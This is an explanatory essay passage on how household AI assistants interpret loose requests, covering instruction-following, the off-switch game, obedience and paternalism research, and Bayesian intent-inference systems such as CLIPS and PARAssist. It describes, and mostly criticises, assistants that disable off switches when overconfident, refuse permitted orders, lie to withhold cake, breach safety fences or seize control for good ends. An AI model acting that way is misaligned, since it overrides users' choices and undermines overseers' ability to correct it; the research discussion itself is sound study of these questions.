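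Engineers partly decide what an assistant serves when they choose how it learns. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that a system that infers goals from behaviour follows revealed preferences, while one that also tries to remove people's cognitive biases is closer to following informed preferences. If a family eats cake every evening, the first kind of assistant could keep buying it, while the second could stop because it treats the habit as a lapse.

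The less a user says, the more the assistant's actions depend on which of these candidates it serves. For the cake, most of them lead to a slice of the chocolate one, though the size may vary. They differ much more under Ruth's open mandate. When the assistant does the weekly shopping, nobody has mentioned cake. Daniel's past purchases are a reason to buy another one, his health is a reason to buy fruit, and the literal instruction gives no answer.

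### Following what the user means

The modest position is that an assistant should do what the user means by an instruction, without trying to serve his deeper wishes. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) traces this idea to the "Do What I Mean" software packages of around 1970, which worked out what a programmer had meant to type and corrected the errors.

Herd extends the idea to far more capable systems in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human abilities in all areas. In his version, called "do what I mean and check", the system learns what people tend to mean by what they say, acts on that, and consults them before doing anything consequential. He doesn't want its goal to be helpfulness, because it would then have to decide for itself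 what counts as helpful.

He models the assistant on a good employee. When her boss first asks for a report, she confirms which report she will prepare, where she will get the figures and when it will be ready. Even if she is certain that he badly needs a holiday, she doesn't arrange a month's cover without asking, because he would probably resent her making the decision for him. An assistant built this way gives Daniel cake, even if it is sure he would later be glad to have had fruit instead.

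Herd argues that developers could build such a system without first working out what is good for people. The approach also tolerates mistakes, because "stop" is an instruction like any other. A user can correct the assistant when he finds that it has misunderstood, and an assistant that roughly understands him can help him do so. A system that pursues its own estimate of what is good for the user may have less reason to stop, because that estimate may imply that he is wrong to ask.

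He also lists dangers, such as a system that takes its goal to extremes and manipulates people into giving instructions it can easily carry out. In a 2025 follow-up, *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, he thinks instruction-following will be harder to achieve than he had supposed, but that developers are more likely to attempt it. He says it is already the main target in practice.

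In a home, the proposal works well for the cake but poorly for "take care of what we need". Gabriel notes that a system can't carry out a similar instruction, "do what is best for everyone", without a view of people's preferences or values. Likewise, the assistant can't do what Ruth means without some view of what the family needs, and Herd hoped to keep that judgement out of the machine. Checking with Ruth first returns some of the judgement to her, but it also interrupts her.

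### Serving wider wants without taking over

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) covers more of what the user wants. The document describes how Anthropic's Claude models should behave, and the company uses it to train them. It asks Claude to attend to five things: what the user wants from this exchange, the goals behind the request, the standards he would take for granted, his right to make decisions about his own life, and his long-term wellbeing. Claude should read the request "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, a user who asks for a word that means "happy" may want several to choose from, and one who wants help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want new arguments in it.

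A software example shows how the five fit together. If a user asks Claude to fix one bug and it notices others, it should mention them, since he presumably wants the whole program to work, but it needn't fix them. If Claude disagrees with how he wants the fix done, it can object but should then do it his way. In the kitchen, the assistant should likewise give Daniel a slice of the right cake. It may mention the fruit salad in the fridge, but if he still wants cake, it shouldn't press the point. Amanda Askell, the document's main author, defends such remarks in Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026). She says that telling people something hard to hear can be a form of care, provided it isn't harsh or mean.

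This works better for the weekly shopping than pure instruction-following. Daniel's remark at breakfast is good evidence about what he wants in the house, and he hasn't requested anything that contradicts it, so the assistant can buy more fruit. It would be odd to ignore the remark just because he didn't phrase it as an order.

This approach makes an assistant's behaviour less predictable. Anthropic asks for an appropriate balance among the five considerations but gives no weights, so one assistant might mention the fruit once and another every evening, and both could fit that instruction. The company accepts that judgement is harder to predict and check than rules, and prefers rules where mistakes would be severe. It also warns that Claude may not always behave as the document describes.

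A comment in *Claude's new constitution*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises the related worry that if a system has complicated goals, people can no longer treat its failure to cooperate as a clear safety warning. At home, if an assistant whose only job is to follow instructions doesn't bring the cake, Daniel knows that something is broken. But if its job includes looking after his wellbeing, he can't tell whether it has malfunctioned or withheld the cake for the sake of his health.

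### Norms in place of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from values, norms and reasons, so preferences are evidence of what matters to someone but shouldn't be what an AI system ultimately serves. The paper also distinguishes liking something as one of its kind from wanting it all things considered. An assistant that has watched Daniel choose chocolate cake over carrot cake a dozen times knows which cake to bring him, but it has learned very little about whether he wants cake tonight.

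The paper favours a contractualist approach over satisfying everyone's combined preferences. This approach asks what terms people with different values could agree on for living together with AI. For a household assistant, that suggests norms attached to its role, which a family can work out by asking what anyone in their home is entitled to expect of a helper, whoever gives the orders. For example, a housekeeper brings an adult the cake he asks for, but leaves the birthday cake and other people's post alone. Under such norms, Daniel's privacy no longer depends on what Ruth wants.

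A household assistant has no settled role. If a diabetic man asks for cake, a nurse might refuse, while a grandmother might bring him two slices because she thinks he is too thin. Both are respectable roles with established norms, and the family has to pick one or invent another. They could make some of these choices themselves, but the manufacturer will have made most of them before the robot arrives.

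### Concern for people other than the user

The positions so far mostly concern how the assistant should serve its user. *AI should be a good citizen, not just a good assistant*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI systems should also take some initiative on behalf of other people, even if this makes them slightly less useful to the user. It compares them to a delivery driver who notices that an elderly resident hasn't collected her post for days and knocks to see whether she is all right. On this view, AI systems should do more than refuse to do harm, because a good person also does useful things that nobody asked for.

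Forethought is mainly concerned with the future influence of AI in government and research, where small tendencies could add up, but its proposal also applies to Daniel's letter. When only Ruth was giving instructions, the assistant could have told Daniel that a letter from the hospital had been lying in the hall for four days. This would have served Daniel, whether or not it benefited Ruth, and the assistant wouldn't have had to open the letter.

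One objection is that companies could use a system's concern for others to spread their own values, so Forethought would limit that concern to uncontroversial acts and have companies publish what they train into their systems. Another is that a system caring about good outcomes in general might try to take control to secure them. Forethought therefore prefers narrow habits, such as warning people when the stakes are high, and would rank them below honesty and human control. It concedes that concern for others could make misbehaviour harder to recognise, because a system caught sabotaging something might have had a kind motive.

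Forethought finds limited room for this kind of initiative in Claude's constitution and less in OpenAI's counterpart, the Model Spec, which forbids the assistant to adopt benefit to society as a goal of its own. In a home, whether such initiative is appropriate depends largely on the act. Telling Daniel about his letter is a small act that leaves the next step to him. Ringing the hospital on his behalf would also show concern for others, but most people would be furious if an assistant did it.

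### Leaving the user a veto

Each of these positions, apart from strict literalism, leaves the assistant with an opinion about what Daniel wants that could differ from his own. Suppose that after the remark at breakfast, it considers cancelling his standing order with the bakery. Cancelling is worth 10 to Daniel if he would welcome it and −10 if he wouldn't, and the assistant puts the chance that he would at 60 per cent. If it cancels at once, the expected value is

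0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it announces the plan and waits, and Daniel vetoes it exactly when it would be bad for him, the loss disappears and the expected value rises to

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, use this reasoning to work out when a robot has an incentive to leave its off switch working. Their robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the act and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Write U for the value of the act to the human. If the human always decides correctly, waiting beats the better of the other two options by

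Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] · P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] · P(U < 0) }.

For the bakery order, the gain is 4, which is the smaller of 6 and 4 and also the difference between 6 and 2. The gain is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot thinks the act could turn out either way. The robot leaves the switch alone because it is unsure what the human wants and treats her decision as information. A robot that is certain its act is good has nothing to learn from her. If it also expects her to sometimes make mistakes, it does better by disabling the switch.

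People do make mistakes, of course. Suppose Daniel decides wrongly at a rate e, so that he sometimes vetoes a good plan and sometimes lets a bad one through. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which exceeds 2 as long as e is below 0.4. The threshold is the same as the assistant's own chance of being wrong. As long as the possible gain and loss are equal, an assistant that is right with probability p should wait whenever e is less than 1 − p. In other words, it should defer to Daniel if he makes fewer mistakes about the matter than it does.

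That makes an assistant's overconfidence harmful. Suppose Daniel is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and the assistant believes it is right 95 per cent of the time when the true figure is still 60 per cent. It estimates that acting at once is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.5, so it cancels the order. In fact, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 5.

A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume a person who errs mostly when little is at stake and who lets the act go ahead with probability

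1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. If β is 5, Daniel decides wrongly about 12 per cent of the time when 10 points are at stake and about 45 per cent of the time when only 1 is. The assistant should then let him decide about the bakery order, but it can settle trifles by itself, even leaving aside the nuisance of constant questions. The paper also has a case in which deference is plainly wrong. A self-driving car that takes a toddler to nursery alone shouldn't offer him a big red off switch.

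### When the user gives the wrong order

In the off-switch game, the assistant proposes an act and the human can stop it. With the cake it is Daniel who has proposed the act, and the assistant has to decide whether to carry it out. Milli and colleagues study this situation. As in the assistance game, only the human knows θ. At each step she gives an order, and the robot either follows it or does something else. The human usually gives good orders but sometimes slips. The robot's autonomy advantage is the average value it adds by departing from them:

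Δ = E[ R(s, a) − R(s, o) ],

where o is the order, a is what the robot actually does, and R(s, ·) is the reward in state s. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of exactly zero.

The paper proves that a robot which infers θ from all the orders so far, and then takes the best action according to that estimate, never does worse on average than an obedient one if its model of the human is correct. Complete obedience is optimal only if the human never errs. One order reflects both what she wants and whatever distracted her just then, but over many orders the distractions tend to cancel out. In simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that affected the reward, the robot's advantage grew over time while its obedience fell, until it followed an order only when the ordered action was the best available.

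The proviso about the model matters most. Suppose that over ten evenings Daniel asks for fruit eight times and cake twice, and that the right dessert scores 1 and the wrong one 0. If both cake orders were slips, an assistant that brings fruit every evening scores 10 and an obedient one scores 8. But if Daniel asked for cake because a friend was visiting, the obedient assistant scores 10 and the other scores 8. An assistant that keeps no record of visitors sees the same ten orders in both cases, so it can't tell when it is annoying him.

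The same flaw can make an assistant refuse an order every time. Suppose an assistant scores food only on taste and nutrition, and rates yoghurt above dry toast on both. However it weighs the two, toast never scores highest, so it will never serve Daniel toast, even when he has an upset stomach and asks only for that. Milli and colleagues prove that this holds generally for robots that infer preferences in this way. In their simulations, a robot that was missing features of the human's preferences obeyed too little, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. A robot with irrelevant extra features obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than one that simply followed orders. A designer who is unsure which reasons for an order matter should therefore give the assistant more of them than it is likely to need.

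The paper also proposes a way to detect a bad model. The robot obeys for a trial period (ten orders in the simulations) and checks how often its model could explain each order on its own. If the model often couldn't, it probably leaves something out, and the robot should keep obeying. This test made up for much of the performance lost to missing features. The paper concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

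The proof gives less support for refusing Daniel his cake than it may seem to, because the simulated humans make random slips and giving in to temptation isn't random. If Daniel asks for cake most evenings, a robot of this kind will conclude that he likes cake and bring it. To override him for the sake of his resolution, it would need a model in which he reliably orders what he doesn't really want. Milli and colleagues mention earlier work that models people as inconsistent over time, but such a model is one more thing the assistant could get wrong, and the assistant could use it to dismiss nearly any order he gives.

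### Disobedience and paternalism

In *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, Mirsky (2025) argues that machines should sometimes refuse commands. Her model is the guide dog, which learns to stay put if its handler tells it to cross when a car is coming. She describes five steps that she and Peter Stone proposed for such a machine. It keeps standing goals such as the handler's safety, works out what he wants now, infers how he plans to get it, checks whether the plan conflicts with a standing goal, and then mediates. It can mediate by suggesting another plan, asking a question or, if necessary, overriding the command.

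The approach works best in cases like a nut allergy. If Daniel is allergic and the assistant knows that the chocolate cake contains hazelnuts, it should tell him before handing him the plate. The allergy justifies holding back the cake, just as an oncoming car justifies a guide dog in refusing to cross. In both cases the user wants to stay alive, is missing a fact, and would change the order at once if told. The assistant hardly needs to disobey for longer than the warning takes.

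Sugar is different, because Daniel knows there is sugar in cake and has decided to have it anyway. An assistant that brings him fruit instead, or claims that the cake has run out, is being paternalistic, meaning that it overrides his choice for his own good. The usual objection is that an adult is entitled to run his own life, even somewhat badly. The assistant is also poorly placed to know whether he is doing so. It has only one sentence from breakfast to weigh against a plain request, and it can't tell whether he has broken his resolution or decided that it allows one slice.

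In Mirsky's more ambitious examples, a warehouse robot breaks through the fence around its work area to carry explosives away from a fire, and a self-driving car exceeds its speed limit because a passenger is having a medical crisis. If the emergency is real, most people would be glad of the exception. But a robot with a faulty smoke sensor would also break through the fence, which was there to contain its mistakes. A standing goal also has to come from somebody. Guide-dog handlers want to be safe, but if a manufacturer gave a household assistant the goal of keeping the family healthy, the assistant would have a reason to hide the biscuits from people who had never asked for that.

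Daniel's remark on Wednesday that he wanted to eat better doesn't justify refusing him cake on Thursday, even if a defender of paternalism would say that the refusal helps him against his own weakness. People often say over breakfast that they want to eat better, without asking anyone to enforce it. If Daniel had said on Monday, "Don't give me any cake this week, even if I ask," then a refusal on Thursday would carry out his instruction. Even then, the assistant should probably let him cancel the arrangement, perhaps after a ten-minute delay, since it can't distinguish a lapse from a change of mind.

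## Inferring what a loose request means

Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to show the children at Ben's birthday party a game, and it teaches the six-year-olds to play dice for money. "I didn't mean that sort of game," she says. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein used a version of this example, with a person in the assistant's place, to ask whether the speaker must have thought of dice and excluded them when she gave the order. Ruth may not have thought about gambling at all, but she is still right that the assistant misunderstood her.

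Part of her intent is therefore what she would say if somebody showed her the dice, and the assistant has to estimate that before it picks a game. Better words could not have conveyed her full intent, because she never had a complete picture in her head.

### Why people understand each other anyway

In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) imagines a builder who calls out "Slab!" and a helper who brings him one. A single word is enough because the helper learned it as part of the job, and a helper with different training would have understood it differently. The builder doesn't have to think "Bring me a slab" while he shouts "Slab!"

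More exact wording helps less than one might expect. Wittgenstein and Shawver's *Aphorism 70-75 from Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* describes "game" as a concept with blurred edges that people use without trouble, just as they follow the order "Stand roughly there" without a marked boundary. Definitions and samples can also be misunderstood. If someone holds up a drawing of a cube and says "Bring me something like this", a person who sees a flat pattern of lines will fetch something different from a person who sees a solid.

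John Searle pointed out that "cut" has the same literal meaning in "cut the grass" and "cut the cake", yet people know to use a mower for the grass and a knife for the cake. Someone who ran a mower over the cake would not have done as he was told. Searle called this know-how the background. Nobody can write all of it into an order, because the extra sentences would need a background of their own.

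Paul Grice explained how listeners work out what a speaker means beyond what she says. They assume that she is cooperating, so that what she says is relevant and she says as much as the purpose requires and no more. If a driver says he is out of petrol and a passer-by answers that there is a garage round the corner, the driver concludes that the garage is probably open, since the answer would otherwise be useless. Grice held helpers to the same standard. A mechanic who needs four screws expects his assistant to hand him four, rather than two or six.

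An assistant can use Bayes' rule to infer what a speaker means. It sets the starting probability of each possible meaning from what it knows about the household's routines. It then assumes the speaker is being cooperative and estimates how likely she would be to choose these words for each meaning.

### Working out "help me with the laundry"

Suppose Ruth opens the washing machine, finds a wet load and says, "Help me with the laundry." For simplicity, assume she wants the assistant to do one of three things: load the machine, move wet clothes to the dryer or fold dry ones. Her sentence fits all three equally well, so it multiplies each probability by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The assistant therefore has to infer which task she means from the scene, here the open machine and the wet clothes inside.

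| What Ruth wants | Belief before | Chance of seeing wet clothes and a just-opened washer | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Moving to the dryer | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Folding | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The products add up to 0.31, and dividing each by that total gives the last column. Loading was the most likely meaning before the assistant looked, and now it is second, well behind the first.

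Grice's point changes the result if Ruth has a handier phrase for one of the jobs. Suppose she nearly always says "put a wash on" when she wants a load put in, and uses the vaguer sentence only a third as often for that job as for the other two. Her choice of the vaguer sentence is then evidence that she wants one of the other jobs done. Multiplying the first product by a third lowers the probability of loading to 0.06 and raises that of moving to 0.87.

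The instruction the assistant has now given itself, "Move the clothes to the dryer", is also underspecified. The jumper in the load would shrink in the dryer, so the assistant has to ask the same kind of question again for each garment.

The starting probabilities could come from a count. If Ruth has asked for help with the laundry twenty times and ten of those requests were for loading, loading starts at 0.5. In a new household, the assistant has no past requests to count, so it has to start with figures from other homes, a language model's estimate or equal probabilities. The chance of the scene could also come from records, or from a model of how people behave when they want something.

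A bad starting belief can outweigh good evidence. Suppose Ruth has always moved the wet clothes herself, so the assistant has rarely been asked to do it and starts with a probability of 0.9 for loading and 0.05 for each of the other two meanings. After the same scene, the probabilities are 0.67 for loading and 0.30 for moving, and the assistant puts dirty clothes in on top of the clean wet ones. The scene is eight times as likely if Ruth wants the clothes moved than if she wants a load put in, but the assistant began by treating loading as eighteen times as likely as moving. A second, independent clue of the same strength, such as Ruth holding the dryer door open, would raise the probability of moving to 0.77.

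That clue has to be independent, though. The wet clothes and the open washer belong to one scene. If the assistant counts them as two separate clues, each with the figures in the table, it will give moving a probability of 0.96 instead of 0.77, and it may stop looking for evidence that would correct the error.

### Turning behaviour into probabilities

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, offer a general way to get these likelihoods from what a person does. They treat any behaviour, including speech, as a choice from a set of options and assume that she tends to choose well. The assistant needs to know which options she had and what each would have meant for its own actions. When somebody switches a robot off, for example, her other option was to do nothing, which would have let the robot carry on. The robot can infer that she preferred a stopped robot to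 whatever it was about to do. If r(c; θ) is the reward from option c when the intent is θ, the chance that she picks it is

P(c | θ) = exp(β · r(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all the options c′ she had. Here a larger β means a more reliable chooser, the reverse of its role in the off-switch formula.

Ruth crosses the utility room to the laundry basket, the washer or the dryer, and a wrong first stop wastes three minutes. If she wants wet clothes moved, she should go to the washer, and with β at 1 per minute she does so 91 per cent of the time. If she wants dry clothes folded, she goes to the washer by mistake 5 per cent of the time. Seeing her at the washer therefore favours moving over folding by about 20 to 1. With β at 0.2, which describes a tired or distracted person, those chances become 48 and 26 per cent, and seeing her at the washer favours moving by less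 than 2 to 1.

The assistant doesn't see the options, so it can get them wrong. If the dryer is broken, the assistant can't infer anything about folding from the fact that Ruth didn't go there. Jeon and colleagues accept this risk to learn from choices that nobody has spelled out.

### The request as part of a plan

Someone who asks for help usually has some idea of what she will do herself and what she wants the helper to do. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant called CLIPS that is based on this assumption. CLIPS models the person as working out one plan for both of them, then speaking and acting on it.

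In the model, the person starts with a goal, such as a table set for three, and plans a sensible division of the work. Her plan may be imperfect, because the model treats inefficient steps as unlikely but possible. Then she carries out her own part. If she speaks, she mentions only a few of the important steps still to come, because a full account would take too long. A language model estimates how likely she would be to describe those steps in the words the assistant heard.

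CLIPS runs this story backwards. For each possible goal g and plan π, it multiplies the starting probability by how well the plan predicts the person's words u and her actions a^H in each state s:

P(g, π | evidence) ∝ P(g, π) · Π P(u_t | s_t, π) · P(a_t^H | s_t, π).

In one test, a simulated person puts three plates on the table and asks, "Could you get the forks and knives?" without saying how many. Setting the table for three would explain both the plates and the request, so the assistant should bring three of each.

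CLIPS then chooses the act with the lowest expected cost across all the goals that remain possible, which may not be the best act for the most likely goal. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of three diners and a 40 per cent chance of four. Fetching a missing set of cutlery takes a minute, and putting back a spare one takes half a minute. Bringing three sets then adds 0.4 minutes on average and bringing four adds 0.3, so the assistant should bring four.

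The same rule sometimes leads CLIPS to go beyond the literal request. In one puzzle, the player asked for one red key but needed two to reach her gem, so CLIPS collected both. In another, the player asked it to unlock a red door. There were two, and CLIPS opened the one that led to both gems she might have wanted.

The shared plan covers the assistant's actions as well as the person's, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave the assistant's own actions out of the product, because the assistant chose them itself and the person's plan didn't cause them. Suppose the assistant gives a 50 per cent chance that Ruth wants help with the table. If she does, her plan has the assistant moving in nine minutes out of ten, and if she doesn't, it has the assistant standing still throughout. The assistant then stands still for a minute because it hasn't decided what to do. If it counted that minute as evidence,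 the probability that she wants help would fall to 9 per cent, and after another minute to 1 per cent, even though the assistant had learned nothing about her. The assistant's actions still change the state of the room, which matters for predicting what she does next.

The researchers tested CLIPS on 30 puzzles with keys, doors and gems, and on 25 tasks in a simulated home. They compared it with versions that used only the person's words or only her actions, with an assistant that followed instructions literally, and with GPT-4V, OpenAI's image-reading model at the time. In the table, precision is roughly the share of the assistant's chosen actions that were right, and recall is the share of the right actions that it chose.

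| Method | Puzzles: precision | Puzzles: recall | Home: precision | Home: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Words only | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| Actions only | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Literal instructions (better version) | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4V | 0.39 | 0.37 | – | – |
| Human raters | 0.83 | 0.85 | – | – |

In the simulated home, the words-only version did nearly everything the person needed but also did a good deal she didn't need. The literal assistant left out almost a third of what she needed, and the work took about one and a half times as many steps with its help as with CLIPS. On the puzzles, CLIPS's answers correlated with those of 100 human participants at 0.93 for the goal and 0.96 for the choice of help.

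These results are from 2024, and the comparison with GPT-4V shows little about present models. GPT-4V saw only the last frame of each puzzle and had no worked examples. The comparison with literal instruction following is still more relevant because it concerns what information the assistant uses. However, the simulated person generally followed a sensible joint plan, as CLIPS assumes people do. The home tasks had 6 to 12 possible goals, and CLIPS checked every one.

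### What this person usually wants help with

CLIPS treats all goals as equally likely at the start, so it would interpret a scene the same way for a young athlete and a man with a bad back. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) takes the user's history into account. The system tracks which jobs a person does alone and which he gives to the robot, and looks for a difference in what the jobs demand of him.

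A vision-language model (GPT-5.4 in the tests), which takes in images as well as text, rates each job as high, medium or low on 15 demands, such as reaching overhead, bending, strength and memory. A simple statistical classifier learns from these ratings which kinds of job the user tends to hand over. When he makes a vague request, the same model lists ten things he might mean and scores each for relevance to the scene and to his recent activities. The system multiplies that score by the classifier's estimate of how likely he is to want help with such a job. With invented numbers, fetching the detergent might score 0.8 for relevance and 0.3 for preference, giving 0.24, while picking up a sock might score 0.6 and 0.9, giving 0.54 and ranking first. The multiplication resembles Bayes' rule, although nobody has shown that the scores are accurate probabilities.

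The home test used the request "help me with the laundry". In each of three scenarios, the system was first shown videos of a user who did some chores himself and asked for help with others. The first user asked for help only when a chore required reaching high, the second only when it required bending down, and the third only when it required lifting something heavy. All three scenarios ended with the same video, in which the user opened the washer, pressed some buttons and made the vague request. As intended, the system most often suggested taking a piece of clothing down from the top of the dryer for the first user, picking a sock up off the floor for the second, and fetching the detergent from a stool for the third.

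At least one of the top two suggestions suited the user and helped to start the wash in 9, 10 and 10 out of 10 trials. When the models did less reasoning, the figures were 8, 10 and 7. Suggestions took about a minute on average with the longer reasoning, which is a long wait for someone trying to start a wash, and a little over 20 seconds with the shorter.

Aliasghari and Nejat also removed parts of the system and found that both the preference score and the recent history mattered. Without the preference score, neither of the top two suggestions matched the user's habit in 7 of 10 trials for the man who avoided reaching and in 6 of 10 for the one who avoided lifting. Without the recent history, the first suggestion in 4 of the 10 reaching trials suited the man's habit, because it involved reaching high, but did nothing to get the wash started.

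Some of the evidence is weak because the research team judged the suggestions itself and hasn't yet run a study with users. The histories were also simpler than most people's, with one clear difference between the jobs a user kept and the jobs he delegated. If Ruth never asks the assistant to fold, she may find folding easy, she may like it, or the assistant may do it badly, and the system can't tell which. It can also miss quick actions, such as pressing a button on the washer, and then offer to do something she has just done. But it does present its suggestions to the user and let him choose.

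### What the speaker left unsaid

Sometimes a request makes the task clear but leaves out a condition on how to do it. MIT AeroAstro's *LLMs help robots understand vague instructions and focus on key details* gives the example of a robot bringing coffee to someone on a video call, who would prefer that it keep away from her and her laptop. If she has guided the robot's arm through the movement and said only "Stay away", the robot has a path to follow but must infer what to avoid.

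Masked inverse reinforcement learning (Masked IRL) combines a demonstration with a vague command, using each to fill in what the other leaves out. In *Masked IRL*, Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025) give a language model the command, the demonstrated path and the shortest path between the same two points, then ask which objects would explain the difference between the paths. If the demonstration detours round the laptop, "Stay away" becomes "Stay away from the laptop".

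A second step tells the robot what to ignore. The system describes each moment with 19 numbers, such as the positions of the arm, the laptop and the person, and a language model marks each number as relevant (m = 1) or irrelevant (m = 0) to the clarified command. As the robot learns a reward from the demonstrations, it pays a penalty whenever the reward changes because of an irrelevant number:

penalty = Σ (1 − m_j) · |r(s with number j disturbed) − r(s)|.

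Without the penalty, a robot that has seen only a few demonstrations may treat a coincidence as meaningful, such as the person always sitting on the left. Unlike deleting the irrelevant numbers, the penalty lets the robot learn from the demonstrations that something matters, even if the language model wrongly marked it as irrelevant.

In simulation, Masked IRL needed on average 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than an earlier method that used language without the masks. The clarifying step was less dependable. When commands left out either the object ("Stay close") or the relation ("Table"), the system's suggestions included the right reading 76 per cent of the time. It offered only 1.12 readings per command on average, so when it was wrong it rarely had a correct alternative. Vague commands mostly made the model treat too many details as important. Clarification raised the share of marked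 details that were relevant from 53 to 71 per cent, compared with 79 per cent for commands that were clear from the start.

The final comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because Hwang and colleagues trained the robot on the most accurate of five rounds of clarification. Each vague command also concerned only one thing, either a table, a laptop or a person. A home has far more objects to stay away from, and Ruth won't want to guide a robot's arm round each of them.

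### What the state of a room shows

Ruth has already supplied some of this evidence by living in the house. Jeon and colleagues point out that shoes at the entrance don't line themselves up, so a neat row shows that somebody cared enough to arrange them. In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) note that an assistant can get such information without asking anyone for feedback.

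Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned the idea into an algorithm. It asks how likely the present state s₀ would be if the people living there had wanted θ, and adds up every past that could have led to it:

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(past ending in s₀ | θ).

If nobody cared about a vase in the middle of a busy room, it would probably have been broken already. A robot that finds it intact can infer that people want to keep it that way, and walks around it without being told to.

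The same reasoning helps with the papers on the dining table. Suppose they have lain there for ten days, and the family has cleared the other half for dinner every evening. If everyone thought they were rubbish, there might be a 20 per cent chance each evening that somebody threw them out, and so an 11 per cent chance that they lasted ten days. If somebody wants them there, the chance of losing them might be 1 per cent an evening, which gives a 90 per cent chance that they lasted. They are about eight times as likely to last if somebody wants them there, which favours leaving them alone. If they had been on top of a wardrobe where nobody looks, they would have lasted either way, and their survival would be almost no evidence that anybody wanted them there.

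Shah and colleagues found that weakness. When the robot knew where the person had started and the vase was nowhere near her route, it learned nothing about avoiding vases and broke the vase on its way to the door. It did better when it didn't know her starting point, because it considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

The method can also discover tasks. The robot saw two apples in a basket, inferred that the person wanted apples picked, and picked more. When it saw a toy train running and a battery missing, it inferred that she wanted the train kept running, but also that she disliked batteries, because either wish would explain the missing battery. These inferences depend heavily on how long the robot assumes she has been acting. If it sees two apples and assumes she had 100 steps to collect them, it concludes that she doesn't much want apples. Overestimating the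 time does less harm when the robot is inferring what to leave alone, because a vase that has stayed intact for longer is stronger evidence that someone protects it.

These experiments took place in small grid worlds where the robot had a complete model of its environment and the researchers had listed the features that might matter. In a real home, people also leave things undone. An assistant that took the current state of the home for the family's ideal would leave wet washing in the machine. Without another goal, the algorithm tends to favour doing nothing, so Shah and colleagues combined what it learned with a separate task. A room may be messy because its owner likes it that way or because they haven't had time to tidy it. Similarly, Daniel may be avoiding the letter that has sat unopened for four days, or he may not have seen it.

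### When the right answer isn't on the list

Bayes' rule only divides probability among the intents on the assistant's list. An intent missing from the list has a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because zero times anything is zero. If Ruth says "Help me with the laundry" because the machine is leaking, an assistant whose list contains only loading, moving and folding will become confident of one of those.

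Suppose the assistant starts out 50 per cent sure that Ruth wants the clothes moved, and gives the other two jobs 30 and 20 per cent. It then sees a puddle in front of the washer, which would happen 5 times in 1,000 if she wanted the clothes moved and once in 1,000 if she wanted either of the other jobs. The assistant is now 83 per cent sure that she wants the clothes moved. Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100 per cent has hidden the fact that none of the three explains the puddle well.

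One fix is to reserve some probability for "something else". Suppose the assistant gives it 10 per cent, shrinks the other three in proportion, and assumes that a puddle appears 5 times in 100 when something else is the matter. Seeing the puddle then raises the chance of something else to about 72 per cent. The assistant still doesn't know what Ruth wants, but it knows not to start the dryer, and it has a reason to look at the floor or ask her. The designer has to guess the figure of 5 in 100, though, because nobody can say how likely a puddle is under an intent that nobody has described, and a low guess brings the old problem back.

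Language models make the list of possible goals longer, which helps a lot with ordinary omissions. GPT-5.4 would probably suggest a leaking machine if it saw the puddle. But a longer list also includes more bad suggestions. PARAssist proposed taking clothes out of an empty dryer, and putting the detergent on top of a washer that had a dryer stacked on it. A long list also requires too much computation for a method that works through every plan for every goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest sampling the likelier goals instead of checking them all, but this could again leave out the right one.

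### People who don't plan

The calculations also assume that Ruth knows what she wants, has worked out who should do what, and acts accordingly, apart from a few random slips. A lower β easily handles random slips by making the assistant trust each action less, but regular lapses are harder to handle, as with Daniel's cake. If Ruth forgets the washing every Thursday, the assistant will wrongly infer that she likes it left in the machine.

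One defence of these models is that they can be useful without describing people correctly. CLIPS matched the judgements of human raters on the puzzles, and people also interpret each other by assuming considerable sense and purpose. This defence is strongest when the person is in the middle of a job. Somebody who has just put three plates on a table probably has a plan for the forks, and if she doesn't, bringing three of each utensil will do no harm.

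Inferring a person's plan from a loose request works less well when they hand over a job because they don't want to plan it. Ruth may say "Help me with the laundry" after a long day with no idea what the assistant should do first. If the assistant looks for a half-stated plan in her request, it will find one she never had. Her instruction on Monday to take care of what the family needs contains even less of a plan. She gave it so that someone else would notice what needed doing and plan it, often without a request from her.

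## Anticipating needs that nobody has stated

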